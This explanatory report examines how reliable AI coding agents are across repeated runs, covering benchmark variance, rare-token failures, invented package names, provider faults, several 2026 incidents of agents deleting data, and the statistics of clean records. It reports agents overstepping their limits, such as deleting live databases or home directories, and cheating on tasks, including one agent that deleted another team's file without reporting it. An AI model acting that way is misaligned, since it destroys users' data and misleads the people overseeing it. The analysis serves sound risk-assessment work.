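Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had engineers write 100 new tasks in large codebases and selected them for difficulty. Seven models attempted each task five times. *CUA-SWE* (2026) covers software with a visual side, such as web pages and games, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) has 17 tasks from engineering simulation. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how well an agent operates a desktop computer, rather than how well it programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in an average run, in at least one of k runs and in all k runs. For the engineering simulation tasks, the three-run figures are estimates from five runs of each task.

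| Tasks | Model | k | Average run | At least one of k runs | All k runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard changes to large codebases (Vrdoljak and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 26.6 | 47 | 9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 23.4 | 36 | 15 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 25 | 1 |
| Games (*CUA-SWE*) | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 50.6 | 62.1 | 34.5 |
| Web (*CUA-SWE*) | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 67.6 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
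| Engineering simulation (*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*) | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 65.9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 68.8 |
| Operating a computer (*cua-speedrun*) | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears in every group. Its results were mixed on 4% of the computer tasks and nearly 28% of the games. Harnesses and settings differed between the experiments, but much of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99. As models improve, p moves towards 1 on familiar tasks, and researchers replace them with harder ones. New benchmarks therefore keep showing wide variation between runs, even if the variation on any given task is shrinking.

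Vrdoljak and colleagues also grade the hard tasks unusually strictly. A typical task has ten criteria, and a run earns full credit only if it meets them all, so some of the mixed results are near misses. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but GPT-6 Astra earned it in every run on more tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 suits a user who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra suits one who needs a single attempt to be right.

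Average scores hide most of the variation between runs on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score of the seven models, with a 95% interval of only ±0.4 points for variation between runs, but it was the least consistent on individual tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports a very steady score for the closely related Claude Fable 5 over three repeats, and in *SWE-NFI* (2026) Claude Code's rate of passing functional tests stayed between 67.1% and 71.9% over five repeats. Both results are averages over many tasks, so they show little about how often a single task would change from success to failure.

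*WatchPoint* (2026) counts such changes. In two parts of an experiment, the same coding model worked on the same 980 tasks at temperature zero. The parts differed only in the help that a simulated user gave after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results, but 113 tasks (11.5%) passed in one part and failed in the other. With a second model, the result changed for 104 of 820 tasks.

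A better harness may make repeated runs more consistent. With the agent harness OpenHands, Claude Opus 5's pass^3 on the engineering simulation tasks rose from 65.9% to 78.8%, while its pass@3 stayed at about 91%. There were only 17 tasks, so this is suggestive at best.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on the same customer service and general assistant tasks. None of the tasks were specifically about coding. The paper scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low for every model and had improved little over the two years.

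This finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because a consistency score can fall when models improve. A model that always fails at a task gets a perfect consistency score, and if a newer model succeeds half the time, the score drops to zero. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

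Small differences in consistency add up over many runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office workflows, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the workflows in an average run and 47.5% in all 20. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% at least once, but only 10.93% in all 20.

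Deleting old temporary files is easy for a good agent in late 2026, so the owner's agent would probably show no variation in a benchmark like this. But an agent that fails 0.2% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding in all five runs, so five runs per task can hardly distinguish it from an agent that never fails.

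## How can a run go wrong in a way that no earlier run did?

An agent can fail for the first time on night twenty-one even if nobody has changed anything. The failure may have been possible every night but not happened until then. The folder may contain something that no earlier folder contained, or the provider's servers may be malfunctioning. Any of these causes can produce a failure rate of 0.2% and twenty clean nights. If the owner restored the disk and repeated the run, the agent would almost certainly do better with some causes, but with others it would fail again every time.

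### One unlikely token

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any token can be drawn at any step unless the software truncates the list of candidates or always takes the top token. The token that leaves out the age limit has a probability of 0.00012, so it is not surprising that it didn't appear in twenty nights.

A long text usually contains some unlikely tokens. If the very unlikely tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a script of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Most are harmless, because an unusual variable name or an odd comment doesn't change what the script does. An unlikely token does harm only if it falls at one of the few places that determine which files the script deletes.

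One unlikely token early in a script changes the probabilities of everything after it. Suppose the script opens with the comment "empty the folder" instead of the usual "remove files older than 30 days". A deletion with no age limit, which would be very unlikely after the usual comment, is now the natural continuation. Every later token can then be highly probable given the text before it, so the finished script looks coherent. A reader who checks it line by line may find nothing odd except the opening comment.

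An agent can recover from a bad start because it sees the results of its commands. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs usually diverge in wording within the first 1% of the trajectory, but *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports that successful and failed runs become distinguishable much later. Lee analysed records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, file systems and databases. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

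For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by the model under study and its relatives to keep the comparison fair. Lee scored each run by dividing the number of tools it shared with the list by the total number of different tools in the run and the list combined. On a scale from 0 to 1, successful runs scored an average of 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero halfway through the runs and became clear only towards the end. Lee concludes that failing runs drift gradually from the usual solution, rather than being decided by a single wrong turn at the start.

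This is good evidence about tasks that an agent fails to finish, but it may not apply to mistaken file deletions. The score depends only on which tools an agent used, so an agent that calls the right deletion tool on the wrong folder gets full marks. A wrong deletion, unlike a search in the wrong directory, may also be impossible to undo. Lee also acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run might affect both the choice of tools and the outcome.

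### Small chances over many steps

Suppose each step of a run has a probability q of causing the failure, whatever happened before. The probability of at least one failure in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 100,000 and the agent takes 200 steps a night, P is 0.2%, which is the failure rate of the owner's agent. When q times n is small, it is almost equal to P. The table keeps q at 1 in 100,000 and changes only the length of the run.

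| Steps in the run | Chance of a failure during the run |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 20,000 | 18% |

An agent can therefore become less reliable per run simply because people give it longer jobs. For the total risk of a 2,000-step run to stay at 0.2%, the risk per step would have to fall to one in a million.

A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step is a demanding standard. The token with no age limit is about twelve times as likely as that, so seventeen draws with such a token among the options would produce the whole 0.2%.

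Some steps in a real run are more dangerous than others, and q is the average over all of them. Of the agent's 200 steps, perhaps 198 only list or read files and two delete something. If each deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing a file somebody needs, the failure rate is again 0.2%. Two more deletions would double that rate, while another hundred listing commands would not change it.

### Mistakes that come in clusters

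The formula also assumes that steps are independent, but an agent's steps build on one another. Lee measured this dependence on 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls. If a call used a tool that was not on the list for the task, the probability that the next call also did so rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1% to about 41%. Lee compared calls within the same run, so runs that were poor throughout can't explain the result. The effect was somewhat stronger in runs that later failed (24.7 points) than in those that succeeded (20.7 points).

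A call to an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake. But if mistakes cluster as these calls do, the clustering raises or lowers the chance of a harmful run, depending on how many mistakes it takes to cause harm.

If a single mistake is enough to make a run fail, clustering reduces the number of failed runs. Ten mistakes spoil ten runs if each occurs in a different run, but only one if they all occur in the same run. So when mistakes cluster, the formula overestimates the failure rate for a given average number of mistakes.

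Harm that requires two mistakes in a row is far more likely when mistakes cluster. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent writes a wrong folder name and then overlooks the resulting warning at the next step. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step, both would occur in succession in about one 200-step run in 50 million. If the first mistake raises the chance of the second to 20%, both occur in succession in about one run in 2,500.

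Agents often overlook such warnings. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs. In 31% of runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed its effects. Because all 95 runs failed, the study can't measure how often agents notice and correct mistakes in successful runs.

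Longer runs may give an agent more chances to recover, so the risks may not simply add up. Lee found that straying from the usual tools made less difference to the outcome in longer tasks, and suggests that these extra chances are the reason. The correlation is modest and, again, concerns mistakes that an agent can still undo.

### A folder that no earlier night had

Some failures depend more on a rare circumstance than on an unlikely output from the model. For example, an agent that deletes every old file it finds might run for twenty nights without harm, then delete a payroll spreadsheet that first turns up on night twenty-one. It would have deleted the spreadsheet on any earlier night had it been there.

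In the simplest case, the agent fails only in dangerous folders. Its failure rate is then the probability that the folder is dangerous multiplied by the probability of failing in such a folder. Very different agents can have the same rate:

| How often the folder is dangerous | Chance of failing in a dangerous folder | Failure rate | Chance that a re-run on the same folder fails again |
|---|---|---|---|
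| Every night | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One night in 50 | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| One night in 500 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |

Twenty clean nights are equally likely with each of the three agents, as long as dangerous folders turn up at random. The owner would notice the difference only after a failure. With the agent in the top row, a re-run would almost certainly succeed, and the owner might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. With the agent in the bottom row, the failure would recur on every re-run and be easy to study, but no number of earlier runs on ordinary folders would have revealed it.

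### How often the same mistake comes back

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and researchers have directly measured how repeatable this mistake is. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who learns of an invented name can register it and upload malicious code under it. The next person who follows the model's advice will install that code.

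Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!*, the largest early study of invented package names. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. The team then picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs, 39% in none, and 18% in some.

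These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact shares may be different today, but the pattern is still informative. The invented names mostly came back in either very few or nearly all of the ten runs, which suggests a mixture of chance errors and stable ones. If every name had about an even chance of appearing in each run, most would have come back in four to six.

Ten runs are too few to show that a name never appears or always appears. A name with a 10% chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all ten about 35% of the time, so a mistake that "never came back" could still return within a few dozen attempts. A name with a 90% chance would appear in all ten runs also about 35% of the time.

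The effects of the sampling settings are consistent with this. In Spracklen's experiments, truncation, which removes unlikely tokens, left the rate of invented names slightly higher on average, as one would expect if many of those names consisted of likely tokens. For OpenAI's models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the rate only slightly, but raising it from 1 to 2 increased it sharply.

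*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) more recently compared eight models, some of them very small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. Always taking the most probable token (temperature zero) lowered this to 19.3%. Removing the random draws therefore cut the rate by about a fifth, and a model at temperature zero would be expected to produce the remaining nonexistent names again from the same prompt.

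Newer and larger models invent fewer package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the experiment can't show how often a model would repeat a name. But all five models invented the same 104 names, which is unlikely to be chance, since the models came from four companies. Churilov suggests shared training data as one cause. For example, many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, and different models may have learned it from the same pages.

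An invented package name can also become harmful without any change in the model's output. As long as nobody has registered the name, installing it fails, and an agent may look for another package and finish its task. An owner could see a hundred such runs and count them all as clean. If an attacker then registers the name, the same command installs the attacker's code.

Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 package names invented by models were registered as real packages within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, which npm removed. Researchers or people protecting the names may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov tested only single replies. An agent that looks up a package before installing it could avoid many of these errors, but a lookup would not reveal that an existing package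 is malicious.

### Faults in the provider's servers

The model's scores pass through a lot of other software before they become text, and errors in that software can make a very unlikely token likely. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about poor answers. On September 17, Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had resolved the incident and published an explanation.

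*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in time. One began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

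If such a fault raised the score of the token with no age limit from −4 to 6, that token's probability would rise to 0.72. Temperature zero would then choose it every time, and truncation would keep it, because these usual protections against rare tokens rely on correct scores.

InfoQ (2025), a news site for software developers, summarised the other two faults. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip, disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

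Routing was also "sticky", so after a request went to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Errors therefore tended to affect the same users repeatedly, while others saw nothing wrong. An agent on such a server could have had a much higher failure rate for the whole night. If the owner repeated the run immediately, it might well fail again, but a re-run after Anthropic had fixed the fault would succeed, and the owner could not tell from the script what had happened.

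The harness can cause similar trouble. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic traced a later series of complaints to changes it made to its coding product in March and April 2026, each of which affected a different part of the traffic. The model had not changed. Wang and colleagues found another example in one of their collections of failed runs. In 45% of the failures on that collection's hand-written systems, the provider's content filter stopped the run with an error, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had produced.

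### Five deletions in 2026

Public reports of agents deleting data suggest how these causes combine in practice. We can only infer from the reported cause whether a re-run would have repeated each failure.

The case closest to a pure accident comes from August. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an earlier error. The agent explained, "Sorry, typo". If that is right, a small slip made a large deletion look like the right next step. A second attempt would probably have gone well, because the deletion depended on a slip the agent would be unlikely to repeat.

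In the PocketOS case, the circumstances contributed more to the failure. The company makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X, as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, dates the deletion to April 24.

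In a re-run, the credential problem that stopped the agent and the overly broad access token it found would both still have been there. But to cause the same damage, the agent would also have had to search for another token, choose deletion as the remedy and target a volume that held live data. It might have stopped to ask at any of these points, so a re-run could plausibly have gone either way. When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The model generated that answer as new text after the event, so it is weak evidence about what led to the deletion.

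Another case from August closely resembles the nightly clean-up. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that agents were leaving junk in the developer Sebastien Guillemot's temporary folder, so he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and delete that subfolder afterwards. The model began reviewing its script. Anthropic's harness classed the work as risky and switched it to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8, which tested the deletion safeguards. The test deleted 700 GB, including a week of work.

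Tom's Hardware attributes the deletion to a collision between variables (the names under which a script stores values such as folder paths) and suggests that the change of model may have contributed. Rerunning the same test script on the same machine would probably delete the same files, but a new AI run is much less certain to involve the same switch of models and produce the same script.

The July incident, in which an agent confused a live database with a test database, looks more repeatable. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma needs a scratch database,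 which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database.

Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt them from outdated instructions. Two tables were missing from those instructions, so they were not recreated. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies.

Prisma empties whatever database it is given as a scratch database, so the command would have had the same effect every time. The agent might not have written that command again, but the same mistake seems quite likely because the live database was directly connected and no separate scratch database had been prepared. Earlier runs could have used Prisma safely for months if none of them had needed this particular comparison.

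In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, the largest loss of files among these cases (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez, traces the loss to a clean-up script that the agent had written and that did not recognise certain links between folders. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. A script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder and deletes its contents will delete the real files in the other location. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git data, which a programmer would normally use to restore earlier versions.

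A script with this flaw works in any folder without junctions and fails in every folder where a junction leads to something valuable. Running it again on the restored project would have deleted the files again. If the agent had written a new script, the outcome would have depended on how often its scripts handle junctions correctly. A single incident can't establish that rate, but someone could measure it by asking the agent for the script fifty times and trying each version on a copy of the project.

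None of these reports includes the number of runs that ended without trouble. If comparable agents made a million runs in those months, five deletions would be one in 200,000, and if they made a hundred million, one in 20 million. Many losses also go unreported, and a deletion of 48,000 files is more likely to make the news than the loss of a single spreadsheet. The incidents are good evidence of how agents fail, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The server's owner, by contrast, knows the number of runs but has seen no failures.

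## How much does a series of clean runs prove?

Twenty clean nights are good evidence that the agent fails on fewer than about 14% of nights. They do not rule out an agent that fails one night in ten, and such an agent would have a 96% chance of deleting a needed file within the next month.

These figures assume that each nightly run is independent, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the owner notices every failure. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a clean record is usually weaker evidence of safety than the figures indicate.

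### The highest failure rate that a record leaves open

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the probability that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 50% failure rate, twenty clean nights would have about a one-in-a-million chance, so the owner can dismiss a rate that high. With a 10% failure rate, they would happen about 12% of the time, so the owner can't dismiss that rate.

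Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the bound is 1 − 0.861, or 13.9%. For large n, the bound is nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

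| Clean runs | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 96% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 82% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% | practically none |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. At one run a night, the owner would need more than four years of clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 0.2%, and 82 years to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

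According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.9%. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. It is correct even though the owner's agent fails on only 0.2% of nights, a rate about seventy times lower than the bound.

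Counting steps instead of nights does not make the record stronger. If the agent takes 200 steps a night, twenty clean nights contain 4,000 clean steps, and the bound per step is only 0.075%. But the next night also has 200 steps, and 200 chances of 0.075% combine to 13.9%, the same bound as counting by night. Twenty executions of one saved script count as a single clean draw from the agent that wrote it, so that agent's failure rate could still be as high as 95%.

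The 13.9% applies only to failures the owner would have noticed in the morning check. If that check catches only half of all wrongly deleted files, the full rate could be as high as 28%.

### The next night and the next thousand

If each nightly run has a 0.2% chance of failing, twenty clean nights in a row are likely, but the chance of at least one failure in a thousand nights is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

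Suppose a thousand owners use this agent. After twenty nights, about 39 of them have lost at least one file and 961 have perfect records. After a thousand nights, about 865 have lost at least one file, so most of the owners with perfect records after twenty nights would have been wrong to expect those records to last.

For a 95% chance that the next thousand nights are all clean, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 19,500. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes 58,404 clean nights in a row, or 160 years. At these confidence levels, each future run requires about 58 clean runs in the past, however many future runs are planned.

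Measured rates for current agents are often higher than the 0.2% assumed here. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which includes crossing boundaries they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example close to the nightly clean-up. An agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

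Most of the rates below come from Gray Swan's own page. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). The last two columns are calculated from the rates in the same way as before.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance of no cheating in 20 runs | Chance of some cheating in 100 runs |
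|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1.6% | over 99.9% |

A user of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore usually see twenty honest runs in a row, but more often than not would see at least one dishonest run in a hundred. Almost half the users of Claude Fable 5.2, which has a dishonesty rate five times as high, would also see twenty honest runs in a row. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish these two models with any confidence, although with Gemini 4 Hydrogen they would include at least one dishonest run nearly every time.

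Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and the last two columns apply only to someone whose tasks are a random mixture of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, an owner whose nightly job resembled that one scenario would have only a 1% chance of twenty clean nights, and everyone else would never see a failure. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Five clean runs of a variant are consistent with a cheating rate of up to 45% for that variant, so the average is known much more precisely than the rate for any particular job.

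### What the owner believed beforehand

The owner would like to know the probability that tonight's run fails. A confidence bound can't give it, because it depends on how likely the different failure rates were before the first run. Bayesian statistics describes that starting belief with a probability distribution, called the prior, and then gives more weight to the rates that made the observed record likely. If f(p) is the prior, the probability of m more clean runs after n clean ones is

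P(m more clean) = ∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ f(p) dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Then f(p) = 1, the integrals are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), and the probability that the next m runs are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For a single further run, this gives a failure probability of 1/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. After twenty clean nights, that is 1/22, or about 4.5%. The probability that the next n runs are also all clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half when n is large.

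Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) and puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure rates near 0 and 100%. It assigns a 6.4% probability to failure rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance that a series of clean runs is followed by an equally long clean series is about 1/√2, or 0.71.

A third prior describes what most people think about a good agent better than either of these. Someone might be 90% sure that the agent never makes this mistake, but have no idea how often it does if they're wrong. The table compares all three priors after twenty clean nights.

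| Prior | Night 21 fails | Next 20 nights all clean | Next 1,000 nights all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 71% | 14% |
| 90% "never fails", 10% uniform | 0.02% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

All three owners saw the same twenty clean nights, but their estimates of the chance that the next thousand will also be clean range from 2% to 99.5%. They can differ this much because twenty nights are too few to distinguish between very low failure rates. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of a clean record over twenty nights, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99.98% chance. The clean record therefore barely changes how likely an owner thinks one of these rates is relative to the other, even though the first agent has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand further nights and the second has a 99% chance.

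The choice of prior matters much less for a single further run once the record is long. After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is 0.33% with the uniform prior and 0.17% with the Jeffreys prior, and the 95% upper bound is 1.0%. Someone who says "it has worked 300 times, so it will very probably work tonight" is right by any of these calculations. The usual objection, that past success proves nothing about the next run, is too strong.

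A real owner also has other information. Thousands of people may use the same agent, and its developer will have tested it. This information belongs in the prior and usually justifies more optimism than a uniform prior would.

How reassuring "very probably" is depends on how much damage a failure would do and how many more runs there will be. A 0.33% chance of a wrong deletion is easy to accept if the folder is backed up, but harder if it holds the only copy. After those 300 clean runs, the chance that the next thousand are all clean is only 23% with the uniform prior and 48% with the Jeffreys prior.

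### Which failure rates a clean record is evidence about

Twenty clean nights are strong evidence against a 20% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.2% failure rate. Kaur works out the limits of this kind of evidence for red-teaming, in which testers send a model requests meant to provoke harmful answers, but the same mathematics applies to an agent's runs.

Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model has a given harm rate with the hypothesis that its rate is half that. The strength of a clean result as evidence is the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 requests, and the probabilities in the middle columns show how strong a clean result on that many requests is at different harm rates.

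| Rate in question | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | How strongly a clean result favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 to 1 |

A series of clean runs should considerably change the mind of a tester who suspects a harm rate of 1%, but hardly affect one who suspects a rate of 0.01%. Whatever the true rate, 520 clean runs give a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this bound instead of only stating that they observed no harm.

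Multiplying the number of runs by a given failure rate gives the expected number of failures, which shows roughly how informative a clean series is. At a 1% failure rate, 520 requests would produce an average of 5.2 failures, so seeing none is surprising and informative. At 0.2%, the owner's twenty nights would produce an average of 0.04, so nearly everyone would see none.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 runs, a tester might compare a given failure rate with half that rate. If the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean runs favour the halved rate by less than two to one. No larger test fits the budget, so stronger support has to come from a different kind of evidence.

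Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. For 520 requests, the two carry equal weight at a rate of 1.33 in 1,000. The clean result is stronger evidence than the failure above that rate and weaker below it. At a rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure on a logarithmic scale.

At 1%, a tester would expect about five failures, so a single failure would still favour the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result. A single failure counts against the model only below a rate of about 2.7 in 1,000. The confidence bound rises only from 0.57% with no failures in 520 to about 0.9% with one. A failure on night twenty-one would therefore prove that the failure rate is not zero, but not that the owner had chosen a bad agent.

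Higher stakes call for stronger evidence. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The regulator should then require evidence of 100 to 1. That takes 915 clean runs if the rate in question is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A few hundred clean runs are enough to reject the hypothesis that an agent fails often, at least if a mistake would do only moderate harm. For rare and very harmful failures, an ordinary user could not collect nearly enough clean runs.

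### Aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier, with much stricter targets. In civil aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years if only one copy is running.

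In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long a test would have to run to produce even one failure. They assumed a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

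Fixing each fault as it appears brings a program closer to the target, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, while the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

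Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a small experimental program and estimated that reaching the aviation target would require removing 17 faults. Finding the last one alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at a thousand times normal operating speed.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives their answer as 275 million miles without a fatality. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the human average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

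Prior knowledge reduces the number of miles needed, but by less than one might hope. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles are enough to give a 95% probability that they meet the target.

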